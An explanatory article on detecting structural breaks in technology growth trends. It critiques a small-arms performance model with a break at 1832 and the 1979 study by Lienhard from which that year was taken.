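# Structural breaks in technology trends: choosing a breakpoint year and testing whether the break is real

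## Growth rates, breaks and the two-line model

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of a trend. In the history of technology, the parameter is usually the growth rate of some measure of performance, which may improve at one pace for decades and then at another. An analyst who suspects a break can split the record at one year, the breakpoint year, and give each part its own rate. *Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019) does this in one of the five growth laws it fits to 800 years of infantry weapons, from bows to assault rifles, with the break in 1832. Most of the theory of breaks comes from econometrics, where the usual subject is national output.

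### Constant growth as a straight line

Suppose a device scores 100 on some index and improves by 2 per cent a year. It gains 2 points in the first year and about 14 in the hundredth, because by then the 2 per cent applies to a much larger number. On an ordinary chart the record curves upwards, and a reader will easily see a "take-off" near the right-hand edge even though the growth rate never changed.

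A logarithmic scale removes the illusion. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so multiplying by 1.02 every year becomes adding 0.0086 every year (the base-10 logarithm of 1.02). Equal steps make a straight line:

log₁₀ y = a + b·t

Here y is performance, t is the year, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope. A steeper line means a higher percentage growth rate, and a bend in the line means the rate has changed.

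Slopes such as 0.0086 are hard to picture, so analysts convert them into doubling times. Doubling a quantity adds 0.30103 to its base-10 logarithm, so at a slope of b per year it takes 0.30103 / b years, or 35 years for a slope of 0.0086. Kott and colleagues use natural logarithms, for which the numerator is 0.69315 and the doubling time is the same.

A technology with a doubling time of 60 years (a slope of 0.0050) improves by a factor of 1.4 over 30 years and by a factor of 2 over 60 years. With a doubling time of 15 years (a slope of 0.0201), the factors are 4 and 16. If a single record contains both rates, one before a break and one after it, a forecast that extends the line depends heavily on whether the analyst believes the break is real.

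### Two lines instead of one

The piecewise exponential model has one constant growth rate up to the breakpoint year T and another after it. On a log scale that makes two straight lines, which may or may not meet. If they meet, the model has a kink at T:

log₁₀ y = a + b·t, up to year T
log₁₀ y = a + b·T + c·(t − T), after year T

The second line starts exactly where the first one ends and climbs at slope c instead of b. If the lines need not meet, the model has a jump, and the second line gets a starting level d of its own:

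log₁₀ y = a + b·t, up to year T
log₁₀ y = d + c·t, after year T

A single exponential has two unknowns, a and b. The kink model has four (a, b, c and T), and the jump model has five (a, b, c, d and T). T counts as an unknown, although it looks like a constant in the formula, because someone has to choose it and a different choice would give different lines. In a 2009 article, the econometrician Bruce Hansen lists the break date among his model's parameters, along with the coefficients and the error variance.

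A jump is a one-off gain, whereas a kink is a change of slope, which compounds for as long as it lasts. Suppose performance starts at 1 and doubles every 60 years, reaching 2 in year 60. If a kink then shortens the doubling time to 15 years, performance reaches 8 by year 90. If it instead jumps from 2 to 4 in year 60 and goes on doubling every 60 years, it reaches only 5.7 by year 90. Textbooks differ on which form to try first. Massey University's *Lecture 18 Piecewise Regression Models* usually requires the lines to join, though it leaves room for judging case by case, and Penn State's *Piecewise Linear Regression Models* allows pieces that are "connected or not connected". The choice matters to forecasters because a model that forbids jumps has to absorb any sudden change of level into its slopes.

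### How well a line fits

The Massey lecture uses a small data set, the winning speeds of the Indianapolis 500 motor race in 55 years between 1911 and 1971. The speeds are in miles per hour, not logarithms, so a straight line means equal yearly gains in speed rather than equal percentage gains, but the fitting method is the same. The race stopped while the United States was fighting in the two world wars, and the lecture puts a breakpoint in the middle of each gap, at 1917.5 and 1943.5. With kinks at those dates, speeds rise by about 2 miles per hour a year before the first war, 1 between the wars and 1.5 after the second.

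A residual is the observed value minus the fitted line's value. The 1911 winner averaged 74.6 miles per hour and the kinked line passes through about 75.7 in that year, so the residual is roughly −1.1. The sum of squared residuals is the total after squaring each residual, which keeps misses above and below the line from cancelling. Least squares, the standard fitting method, gives the line with the smallest sum.

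R-squared compares that sum with the sum left over when the analyst predicts the average every time, and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. In Penn State's example, which relates the strength of 18 batches of concrete to their water content, the two sums are 1.620 and 26.338, so R-squared is 1 − 1.620/26.338, or 0.938. R-squared is a poor guide to breaks for two reasons. It always goes up when an analyst adds variables, even meaningless ones, as the course notes *Model Evaluation and Selection* point out. It also starts very high for any series that mostly climbs. A single straight line through the Indianapolis speeds already reaches 0.980, so a better model can add at most 0.020.

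The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, charges for the extra parameters. Its standard form, which the course notes *Model selection* give, is

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

where L is the likelihood (how probable the fitted model makes the observed data), k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. Lower is better. Kott and colleagues print the penalty as 2k ln n, twice the standard one. For ordinary least squares the first term becomes n ln(SSR/n), with SSR for the sum of squared residuals, and this is the version in *Selecting predictors*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook. With 55 races ln n is about 4, and a new parameter pays for itself only if it cuts the sum of squared residuals by about 7 per cent.

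Massey's three sums, put into this formula, give the following scores. Each count of parameters includes the error variance.

| Model of the Indianapolis speeds | Sum of squared residuals | R-squared | BIC, breakpoints not counted | BIC, both breakpoints counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 595 | 0.980 | 143.0 | 143.0 |
| Two kinks | 452 | 0.984 | 135.9 | 143.9 |
| Two jumps, with changes of slope | 325 | 0.989 | 125.7 | 133.7 |

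The model with two kinks does clearly better than the single line if the breakpoints are not counted as parameters. Counting 1917.5 and 1943.5 as two more parameters removes this advantage. The model with jumps does best on either count, but almost all of its gain over the kinked model comes from a drop of 7.1 miles per hour at the Second World War. According to the lecture, speeds did not really fall then but stopped rising during the years without a race, and a gap like this in the record can look like a jump.

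A significance level is the rate of false alarms an analyst accepts. At the 5 per cent level, about five of every 100 series with no break will appear to have one by luck. Software usually reports a p-value instead, which is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no break. For the two kinks in the Indianapolis speeds, the p-value is 0.0009. This is not the probability that the speeds had no break, and it is correct only if whoever chose 1917.5 and 1943.5 did so without regard to the speeds.

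### Whether there is a break, and when

In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) asks two questions in the proper order: "Is there a structural break? If so, when?" They need different methods, and answering one does not answer the other.

The usual way to find the break date is to try many dates and keep the one that fits best. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe the general case, with any number of breaks at unknown dates. The analyst fits the model for each admissible set of dates and keeps the set with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For a single break, this means fitting the two lines at each admissible T and choosing the T with the smallest sum. Some year always fits best, so the procedure returns a date even for a series that grew at one rate throughout, and the date alone doesn't show whether the break is real. In an example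 from Hansen's slides, a model of US GDP on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, the best-fitting break was in the last quarter of 1980, but the minimum of the sum of squared residuals was so poorly defined that he judged the result consistent with a weak break or with none.

Researchers can also detect a change without learning when it happened. Hansen (1992) presents tests for unstable parameters that need no candidate date, and cautions that they are not designed to find the timing of a break.

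The most serious danger lies in how the analyst chooses the year to test. The Chow test, the standard test for a break at a given date, has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate only if the analyst picked the date without knowing how the series behaved around it. Hardly anyone works like that. A common approach is to plot the data, notice a bend and test it. Hansen objected in 1992 that this may simply pick out a date that happens to suggest a change when none took place, and that the usual threshold is then invalid. In *Nonlinear regression*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos put bends at 1940 and 1980 in the winning times of the Boston marathon after "simply eyeballing" the chart. They warn that breakpoints found this way can lead to overfitting, where a model follows the accidents of the past and forecasts badly.

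A more respectable option is to use the year of a famous event, such as a war, an invention or a crisis. The analyst can then say in good faith that the date came from outside the data. Hansen accepts this only where the researcher can argue that the choice of event was independent of the series, and his example shows how hard that is. People believe that the oil shock of 1974 slowed economic growth because growth did slow after 1974, so anyone who tests for a break in output that year has indirectly used the data to choose the date. The Indianapolis breakpoints are a milder case. The dates of the world wars don't depend on motor racing, and the Massey lecture lists wars among the events that can reasonably serve as known breakpoints. But the lecture begins with a plot that already seems to show three separate segments, and a war that had no visible effect on the plot might never have become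 a breakpoint.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured how often a search for the break date finds a break that isn't there. He generated 1,000 artificial series from each of two models of US output after the Second World War, neither of which contained a break. In every series he computed the test statistic for nearly every quarter and compared the largest with the ordinary 5 per cent threshold. The test found a break in 98 per cent of the series from one model and, after rounding, 100 per cent of those from the other. These rates were so high partly because the textbook threshold was too low for these series even at a date fixed in advance. With thresholds corrected for that, the false-alarm rate was still 65 per cent for one model and 72 per cent for the other.

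Christiano also tried a narrower search, closer to what an analyst with a known episode in mind would do. He looked for the best break only between 1973 and 1978, around and after the first oil shock. The corrected test then gave a false alarm in 17 to 20 per cent of the series, fewer than before but still more than three times the nominal rate of 5 per cent. Testing a single year would bring the rate back to 5 per cent, provided that the year was chosen without looking at the data. Christiano doubted that a reader could ever be sure of this. A researcher may honestly report having considered only one date, yet have got it from a colleague who had looked through the whole record. The true false-alarm rate then depends on the colleague's search, which the researcher cannot describe.

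## The small-arms model with a break at 1832

Kott and colleagues took the breakpoint year for their small-arms study, 1832, from a 1979 article by John Lienhard on the pace of technological improvement. They don't report fitting the model with any other year. They mainly wanted to find a regular long-run trend for a class of devices that has no agreed measure of performance, and the model with a break was one of five growth laws they tried.

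The work exists in two versions, and the 2019 preprint is the fuller one. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2021) gave research managers a shorter account in *Anticipating the Next Technology*. The 2021 version has the same table of results, but it corrects the formula for the break model and gives more detailed reasons for preferring a different model.

### One index for bows and assault rifles

The data cover about 120 weapons, mostly Western European and American. Each had to fire projectiles, be a foot soldier's primary weapon and be usable by one person. These criteria exclude pistols, submachine guns and any machine gun that needs an assistant.

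No single attribute of these weapons climbs steadily. Muzzle energy, the kinetic energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon, rises from about 110 joules for a longbow of 1180 to 3,350 for the Brown Bess, a British flintlock musket of 1722, then falls to 1,660 for the M27, an American assault rifle of 2008. Measuring performance by muzzle energy alone would therefore rate the modern rifle about half as good as the musket.

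Kott and colleagues therefore combined four attributes in one number, which they call a Figure of Regularity (FoR). The method goes back to a 1973 study of jet engines, in which Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson found that a weighted sum of the logarithms of an engine's attributes was correlated with its date of introduction. For small arms the index is

FoR = k · V^2 · D^a · M^b · R^c

V is the muzzle velocity in metres per second, M the projectile's mass in kilograms and R the maximum rate of fire in rounds per minute. D is the maximum effective range in metres, the distance at which an infantryman has an acceptable chance of hitting and disabling the target. The exponents act as weights, and k only sets the starting level.

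The authors fitted the weights together with the growth law, looking for the closest match between the index and the growth curve. Doubling all the exponents and the growth rate together leaves the match just as good, so the data do not determine the overall scale. They therefore fixed the exponent of velocity at 2, its value in the formula for kinetic energy.

With the weights that belong to their preferred growth law, and in base-10 logarithms, the index becomes

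log FoR = −5.96 + 2.0 log V + 2.35 log D + 0.61 log M + 0.39 log R

The Brown Bess fired a ball of 0.0321 kilograms at 457 metres per second, three times a minute, with an effective range of 75 metres:

log FoR = −5.96 + 5.320 + 4.406 − 0.911 + 0.186 = 3.04

The index itself is then about 1,100. It has no unit and is meaningful only when compared with other weapons or with the curve. The preferred growth law gives a logarithm of 3.25 for 1722. The Brown Bess is 0.21 lower, so its index is about 39 per cent below the curve's value.

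The preprint lists the attributes of eight weapons. The last two columns give the logarithm of each weapon's index and the value of the preferred curve, model B, in the same year.

| Weapon | Year | Velocity (m/s) | Range (m) | Projectile (g) | Rounds per minute | log FoR | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 47 | 75 | 102.3 | 5 | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Crossbow | 1250 | 45 | 75 | 84.0 | 2 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
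| Handgonne | 1350 | 149 | 25 | 38.0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 240 | 50 | 27.8 | 1 | 1.84 | 1.54 |
| Wheel-lock musket | 1595 | 456 | 75 | 30.0 | 1 | 2.84 | 2.29 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 457 | 75 | 32.1 | 3 | 3.04 | 3.25 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 437 | 270 | 19.8 | 7 | 4.33 | 4.71 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 900 | 550 | 4.1 | 700 | 6.04 | 6.40 |

Different attributes raise the index at different times. The Brown Bess musket has the same effective range as the longbow and fires more slowly, so its whole advantage comes from velocity. From the Brown Bess to the M27, the logarithm of the index rises by 3.00. Range adds 2.03, rate of fire 0.92 and velocity 0.59, while the lighter bullet subtracts 0.55. The handgonne, an early hand-held gun, scores about a sixth of what the longbow does.

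The paper leaves it to later research to determine whether such an index measures performance at all. It also warns that nobody can design a better weapon merely by raising the index.

### Five growth laws and their scores

All five laws describe how the index changes with time:

- Model A is a single exponential.
- Model B, the "quadratic exponential", has a growth rate that rises by the same amount every year.
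- Model C, the "cubic exponential", has a growth rate that rises with the square of time.
- Model D, the double exponential, has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, an idea from the futurist Ray Kurzweil.
- Model E is the piecewise exponential, with its break in 1832.

In natural logarithms, the corrected formula for model E is

ln FoR = θ₂ + θ₁·t, up to 1832
ln FoR = θ₃ + θ₄·t, after 1832

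with θ₄ greater than θ₁. The preprint has the same two parameters on both sides of 1832, an evident misprint, since that would leave no break at all. The corrected version allows a jump. The condition on θ₄ also rules out a slowdown, so both the date and the direction of the change were assumptions. Neither version gives the fitted values of the four parameters. A reader therefore cannot tell how much faster small arms improved after 1832 according to model E, or whether its two lines meet there.

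Model B's fitted curve is available:

log FoR = 1.0 + 0.00000827 · (t − 1200)²

The curve's slope is zero in 1200 and rises steadily from there. The doubling time falls from 182 years in 1300 to 61 in 1500, 29 in 1832 and 23 in 2000, with no abrupt change in 1832.

The paper scores each law by R-squared, BIC and a hold-out error, which measures how badly a model fitted to earlier weapons forecasts later ones. The hold-out error is a mean absolute percentage error (the average size of the misses as a fraction of the true values), averaged over three checks. The final column below shows how many times better the M27 scores than the Brown Bess, both described above, under each law's exponents.

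| Growth law | Exponent of range | Exponent of mass | Exponent of rate of fire | R-squared | BIC | Hold-out error | M27 relative to Brown Bess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, exponential | 1.81 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.942 | −303 | 0.133 | 57 |
| B, quadratic | 2.35 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.955 | −326 | 0.112 | 1,000 |
| C, cubic | 2.70 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.950 | −315 | 0.179 | 36,000 |
| D, double exponential | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.955 | −318 | 0.114 | 740 |
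| E, break at 1832 | 1.64 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.961 | −334 | 0.153 | 1,800 |

The model with the break fits best on both R-squared and BIC. But it does badly in the hold-out checks, where every other model except model C does better, even the plain exponential.

Kott and colleagues chose model B and explain why most fully in the 2021 article. B has two parameters, compared with three for D and four for E. Only E has a better BIC or R-squared, and B has the lowest hold-out error. They also judged that the five laws differed "relatively little" in how well they fit the data. In the preprint, they had already set aside model A because its exponent for rate of fire, 0.02, makes that attribute almost worthless. They found this implausible because weapon makers have always paid so much attention to firing faster.

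The paper that presents the 1832 model thus does not adopt it. The model's better fit still needs explaining, since a gap of 8 in BIC would usually count as strong evidence. If the two models start out equally likely, that gap corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1 in favor of the 1832 model.

### Each growth law has its own index

The final column of the table shows why the scores are hard to compare. The M27 scores 57 times as high as the Brown Bess on model A's index and 36,000 times as high on model C's. The exponents differ between models, so the five laws describe five different quantities.

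The weight given to rate of fire directly affects the evidence for a break. Rate of fire rose more than any other attribute, from 3 rounds a minute for the Brown Bess to 700 for the M27, and most of the increase came after the Berdan rifle of 1870, which fired only 7. An index that gives rate of fire a large weight will therefore rise faster late in the record. Model A, which is a single straight line, fits best with an index that nearly ignores rate of fire, while Model E, which can bend upwards after 1832, fits best with one that weights it heavily.

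On model A's index, the yearly growth rate between the Brown Bess and the M27 is 1.9 times the rate between the longbow and the Brown Bess. On model E's index, it is 3.7 times. Both indexes show some acceleration, but half or more of the apparent acceleration can depend on the weights, which themselves depend on the growth law being tested.

BIC scores are comparable only between models of the same observations. Here the attributes of the weapons stay the same, but each model fits its growth curve to a different index. The difference of 8 between E and B and the odds of 55 to 1 therefore don't have their usual meaning. R-squared has the same problem, and it is high for every law partly because each index was built to follow its curve.

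The hold-out errors are affected too. They are almost certainly percentages of the logarithm, since the Berdan and the M27, both included in the fit, differ from model B's curve by factors of more than 2 on the raw index. At a log index of 5, an error of 0.112 would then mean missing the true value by a factor of about 3.6. The percentage error for a given miss would also depend on the size of the logarithm, which differs from one index to another.

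A fairer comparison would fix one set of weights before fitting and fit all five laws to the same index. The weights would have to come from somewhere other than these fits, because weights from model B or model E would favour the model that produced them. Experts on infantry weapons could supply them, or the analyst could repeat the comparison with several plausible sets and check whether the ranking changes.

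### The cost of counting 1832 as a parameter

Model E's four unknowns, θ₁ to θ₄, do not include the breakpoint year. If 1832 counts as a fifth, the standard penalty for 120 weapons adds ln 120, or about 4.8, to model E's score. The score then rises from −334 to about −329, and model E's lead over model B shrinks from 8 to about 3. This reduces the odds in favor of model E from about 55:1 to about 5:1.

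With the doubled penalty that Kott and colleagues print, the penalty for the year is 9.6 points, and model E falls between 1 and 2 points behind model B. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how heavily the year is penalized. A year found by searching can deserve a heavier penalty than an ordinary parameter.

There is a case for testing the 1832 break without correcting for the choice of year, because Kott and colleagues did not search their own data for it. Lienhard had published the date four decades earlier. But they also explain that 1832 looked plausible for small arms because important inventions, such as the percussion cap and the Dreyse gun, came in the decades around it. Because knowledge of how firearms developed helped justify the date, it is difficult to treat 1832 as independent of the firearms record, even if no one ran a fit to find it.

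It is also unclear how much of model E's advantage comes from choosing 1832 without fits at other years to compare. Two lines can fit any curve that steepens over time better than a single straight line, so a break at 1800 or 1870 might have done as well or better. Charting the fit for every possible break year would settle this with a few minutes of computing, as long as the index weights stayed the same throughout.

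### Forecasts made from 1800

The published hold-out error is the average of the errors from three forecasts. Two use only data up to 1800, one to predict weapons from 1800 to 1900 and the other to predict weapons from 1800 to 2015. The third uses only data up to 1900 to predict weapons from 1900 to 2015.

A forecaster in 1800 would have no data on weapons from after 1832, so could not estimate model E's second slope. Kott and colleagues do not explain where that slope came from in the first two checks. They say only that the "FoR parameters" came from data available in 1800, and in their results table this label covers the exponents of the index, not the growth rates.

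They may have simply extended the first line. Model E would then be identical to model A in both checks, because each is a single exponential up to 1832. The whole difference between model E's average error of 0.153 and model A's 0.133 would have to come from the check that begins in 1900, where model E's error would be 0.06 higher. Alternatively, they may have estimated the second slope from the full record. The forecast from 1800 would then have used information about how fast weapons improved over the next two centuries, so these checks would not have been true forecasts.

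Only the check from 1900 can show whether recognising a break helps a forecaster, because by then there are 68 years of data on weapons from after 1832. A slope fitted to such a short period could easily mislead over the following 115 years, but it would be a real forecast, and its result would be worth knowing. The paper reports only the average of the three checks, so readers cannot see the 1900 result separately. The poor hold-out score is therefore weaker evidence against model E than it seems, but it does not support the break either.

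Model B's growth rate already rises before 1800, so it predicts faster growth afterwards without using any nineteenth-century data. This gives it an advantage in the comparison that is unrelated to 1832. The advantage is a strength of the model if small arms accelerated gradually, and the low error of 0.112 supports that view as far as the different indices allow.

### A second study with a sharper break

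Kott (2020), in *Toward universal laws of technology evolution*, also applied the two-line model to a much wider range of weapons, which he calls mobile direct-fire systems, from 1300 to 2015. They include foot soldiers with bows, muskets or rifles, mounted soldiers, horse-drawn artillery, anti-tank guns and tanks. In a post about the study's sources, the military historian Christopher Lawrence says it covers 195 systems (Lawrence, in *Data Used for the ARL Paper*).

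A tank weighs hundreds of times as much as an infantryman, so this index needs more variables. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army research uncovers law-like progression of weapons technologies* (2019) describes it as a weighted sum of the logarithms of a system's mass, speed, effective range, crew, rate of fire and projectile energy. The index's expected value depends on the system's mass as well as the year.

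*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019), an article for general readers, identifies the key part of the formula as the maximum kinetic energy a system can direct at its target per unit of time and per unit of its own mass. This quantity doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. At those rates, it grew roughly 470-fold in the 532 years from 1300 to 1832 and roughly 4,700-fold in the 183 years from 1832 to 2015.

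A fourfold change in the doubling time is much larger than any change in model B, where the doubling time for small arms falls gradually from 29 years in 1832 to 23 in 2000. In 2019, Kott described a sharp break for one collection of weapons and, with Perconti and Leslie, a smooth acceleration for another that overlaps with it. The two results don't contradict each other outright, because the indices differ, but they show how much the shape of the trend depends on the choice of weapons and attributes.

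The direct-fire study adds less support for 1832 than one might expect from its 195 systems, because infantry weapons appear in both studies and both draw on the same data report by Kott. Tanks, anti-tank guns and assault guns exist only in the last century of the record, so a change in the mix of systems could affect the second line even after an adjustment for mass. Kott's article also does not report a test of the break. He attributes the inflection around 1830 to the Industrial Revolution, the American and French revolutions and other developments. He also writes that others had noticed it in several technologies, so he already knew of the proposed change in that decade.

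The bend in the 1830s could also mark a shift from one technology to the next, rather than a lasting change in the pace of invention. In Kott's description of the chart, smoothbore firearms plateaued between the mid-1600s and the early 1800s, and rifles then improved rapidly from the mid-1800s. He sees the long trend as a sequence of such S-curves, in which each technology starts slowly, speeds up and levels off until another overtakes it. He expects the second line to continue, though he acknowledges in Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050* (2019) that the model cannot predict advances such as directed-energy weapons.

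### Judgement calls in the data

The Army Research Laboratory published the data in two reports. Lawrence (2020), in *Two ARL Reports*, dates them to May 2019 and January 2020. The small-arms preprint uses the first report. The 2021 article refers readers to the second, an extended version, but its own results match the preprint's to the last digit.

Many entries rest on judgement. For most weapons a source gives the date of design or introduction, but for some Kott and colleagues had to assume one. The measurements also vary in quality. Krenn, Kalaus and Hall, in *Material Culture and Military History*, report test-firings of genuine early modern guns in Graz in 1988 and 1989, which provide unusually good figures for muzzle velocity. The guns were extremely inaccurate even under the best conditions, so the "effective range" of early firearms is a matter of opinion. Because range has an exponent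 of 2.35 in the index, giving the Brown Bess an effective range of 100 metres instead of 75 would nearly double its index, equal to 34 years of progress under model B.

The oddest entry is in the direct-fire study, for the harquebusier, a lightly armoured cavalryman of the early seventeenth century who carried a gun and a sword. Lawrence noticed that his rate of fire was listed as 30 a minute, when no other muzzle-loading weapon in Kott's printed sample had more than 3. Kott explains in a data note that the figure refers to sabre blows. The harquebusier could often fire only once, at the start of a fight, with an energy of about 1,600 joules, and each sabre blow delivered about 100. Kott chose an intermediate value of 500 joules per "shot" and gave the soldier an artificial projectile mass and velocity to match.

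Thirty shots of 500 joules each deliver 15,000 joules a minute. One shot and 30 sabre blows would actually deliver 4,600 joules in the first minute, so the harquebusier's entry is more than three times what the two weapons could deliver together. One entry in 195 will hardly move a fitted line, and this one isn't in the small-arms data, which exclude mounted soldiers. But it shows how much a point on the chart can depend on interpretation.

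The treatment of automatic weapons matters more for the break. Lawrence points out that Kott's rates of fire are cyclic rather than sustained, meaning they measure how fast the mechanism can fire, without allowing for aiming, reloading or overheating. The two rates are close for a musket, which has to be reloaded by hand after every shot, but far apart for an assault rifle. If the M27's 700 rounds a minute became 70, its index would fall by a factor of 2.5 with model B's weights and 4.5 with model E's. The correction would apply only to automatic weapons, all of which came after 1832, so it would flatten the second line and leave the first unchanged.

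## Where the year 1832 came from and whether firearms history supports it

The year 1832 comes from *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979), which compared how fast 14 technologies had improved, from mechanical clocks to printed circuits. The article covers technology in general and has no category for weapons. Military aircraft set some of its air-speed records, but they are included only as examples of fast transport.

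For each technology he chose a measure of quality that engineers had clearly wanted to improve, such as a clock's accuracy or a steam engine's efficiency at turning heat into work. He assumed that quality grows exponentially and calculated the time constant, which is the number of years quality takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). The efficiency of steam engines grew by a factor of 2.5 every 30 years, so their time constant is 30 / ln 2.5, or about 33 years. A time constant of 40 years is equivalent to a doubling time of about 28 years.

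| Technology | Measure of quality | Period | Time constant (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 45.1 |
| Steam power | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 32.6 |
| Human flight | Maximum height | 1792–1961 | 31.0 |
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 48.5 |
| Well drilling | Depth | 1841–1962 | 32.5 |
| Low temperatures | Inverse of temperature, adjusted | 1860–1936 | 9.8 |
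| Diving vehicles | Depth | 1865–1960 | 24.2 |
| Incandescent light | Light per watt | 1880–1960 | 16.1 |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 13 |
| Radio | Broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 3.1 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Maximum height | 1926–1957 | 4.5 |
| Particle accelerators | Particle energy | 1930–1960 | 2.6 |
| Computers | Bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 1.1 |
| Printed circuits | Components per circuit | 1959–1976 | 1.4 |

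Four of these technologies began before 1830. Their time constants range from 31 to 48.5 years, and Lienhard put the early level at around 40. For the ten that began later, he fitted a curve in which the time constant T shrinks exponentially with the year t in which the technology began:

T = 40 · e^(−(t − 1832)/35.8)

In 1832 the exponent is zero and T is 40, so 1832 is where the curve for the ten later technologies, extended backwards, reaches the level of the four earlier ones. No event in the data dates from 1832. The fit is close, with a correlation of 0.92.

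The formula also describes a gradual change, so a technology begun in 1833 improves at almost the same rate as one begun in 1831. The time constant falls to 20 years for technologies begun in 1857 and to 10 years for those begun in 1882.

### How well 14 technologies can date a change

No technology on the list began between 1803 and 1841, so the data have a 38-year gap around 1832, the date they are supposed to establish. The first entry after the gap, well drilling, has almost the same time constant as steam power and shows no acceleration. The first clearly faster entry is low-temperature technology, from 1860. Without the fitted curve, a reader could put the change anywhere between 1803 and 1860.

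The curve narrows down the breakpoint year only if the early level was 40 years, which is hard to establish from four cases. The curve reaches the early level in 1841 if that level was 31 years, the lowest of the four, and in 1825 if it was 48.5 years, the highest. Even if the level was exactly 40 years, the scatter of the ten later points leaves a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range built to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time) of about 1795 to 1852.

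The result also depends on which modern technologies are in the sample. Dropping low temperatures moves the crossing year to 1839, and dropping diving vehicles moves it to 1827. Dropping the four technologies with the shortest time constants (radio, particle accelerators, computers and printed circuits) moves the year the curve reaches 40 to 1825. The confidence interval then stretches from the mid-1500s to the 1850s, because the remaining six technologies provide little information about when the decline began.

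Lienhard left out bridge spans, building heights and ship sizes because he thought engineers had no strong motive to pursue size for its own sake. He adds that some of the examples he left out would have helped his argument. But another analyst could reasonably have chosen other technologies, and would then have found a different year.

The fit depends heavily on the starting date chosen for human flight. Lienhard uses 1792 because of the early balloons, but he explains that altitudes could rise very little until fliers had breathing equipment, and he dates the growth itself to 1923–1957. If flight were entered at 1923 instead, its time constant of 31 years would be far above the curve's prediction of about 3 years for that date. The correlation would drop from 0.92 to 0.76. The best-fitting year would barely move, to 1831, but the confidence interval would run from the 1690s to the 1860s.

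Lienhard was confident in the acceleration, calling it an empirical fact drawn from "an enormous amount of data", but he was less precise about its date. The article variously places the change in 1832, in the 1830s and in the middle of the nineteenth century. In a later University of Houston radio talk, *Double in a Lifetime*, he says that the old rule held for every technology begun before 1840. The talk uses round numbers throughout, so he may not have meant to revise his estimate. Still, anyone who had taken the date from the talk would have put the break in the small-arms model eight years later, also on Lienhard's authority.

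### One old technology or a chain of new ones

A more basic problem with borrowing the year is that Model E contradicts Lienhard's conclusion that a technology keeps its rate of improvement once serious growth has begun, and that only new technologies improve faster. In Model E, a family of devices already centuries old begins to improve faster in 1832. Lienhard's data show land transport improving at a single rate from 1803 to 1965, with no change in the 1830s. Clocks, the only technology on the list with a history nearly as long as that of firearms, also kept one rate until the 1920s.

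His definitions produce some of this constancy. When a technology slows down, as steam power did after about 1850, he calls it complete and stops counting. When a new development changes the character of a device, he calls it a replacement and starts a new entry. Many departures from a constant rate therefore never count against the rule, which weakens it as evidence against a break in firearms.

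The best defence of model E is that small arms are several technologies. A flintlock musket and a magazine rifle do the same job, but they work differently enough to count as separate inventions. If each new type improves at the faster pace of its own time, and armies keep switching to the newest type, then improvement speeds up across the whole family even though it doesn't within any single type. This fits Kott's picture of weapons history as a series of S-curves.

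Land transport complicates this defence. Lienhard puts steam cars, locomotives and motor cars on one line as a single technology, but he treats aircraft as a replacement, with a time constant of 13 years. His rule predicts no break if rifles followed muskets as motor cars followed steam cars, but it allows one if rifles were a replacement, as aircraft were. The article gives no firm way to decide which comparison fits.

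The defence also implies that growth speeds up with every new type, whereas model E has one constant rate from 1832 onwards. The formula gives a time constant of 31 years for a type begun in 1841, the year Prussia accepted its first breech-loader, 11 years for the box magazine of 1879, and less than 2 years for the assault rifle of 1944. The last figure would mean that assault rifles became 2.7 times better every 21 months, which they have not. On the small-arms index, model B's time constant for 1944 is about 35 years. A chain of new technologies could explain why small arms accelerated, but it doesn't imply model E's two straight lines or a change between them in 1832.

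### Dating the inventions

Kott and colleagues also thought 1832 plausible because major firearms inventions came in the decades around it. Checking this against the history requires choosing which date to use for each weapon, since an army may adopt a weapon long after its invention and take years more to issue it. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army, puts the usual delay between invention and adoption at 15 to 20 years. Armies were slow to adopt new weapons because they had stocks of old ones to use up and senior officers who had made their careers with the old ones.

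Most of the dates below come from Hariri and Wingender's *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (2025), which records when countries adopted 29 weapons technologies, seven of them small arms. The dates for metallic cartridges come from Reason's *Fast Reloading of Guns in the 19th Century*.

| Innovation | Invention | First military adoption | General issue | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percussion lock and cap | 1807 (lock), about 1814 (cap) | 1830s | 1830s–1840s | Reliability |
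| Dreyse needle gun | Late 1830s | 1841 | 1848 in Prussia; breech-loaders in most armies by 1870 | Rate of fire; loading while lying down |
| Minié ball | 1849 | About 1850 | 1850s | Range and accuracy of ordinary infantry |
| Metallic cartridge | 1853 | 1860s | 1870s | Rate of fire |
| Repeating rifle | 1860 (tubular magazine), 1879 (box magazine) | 1860s | 1880s | Rate of fire |
| Smokeless powder | 1885 | Late 1880s | 1890s | Concealment, clear view of the target, muzzle velocity |

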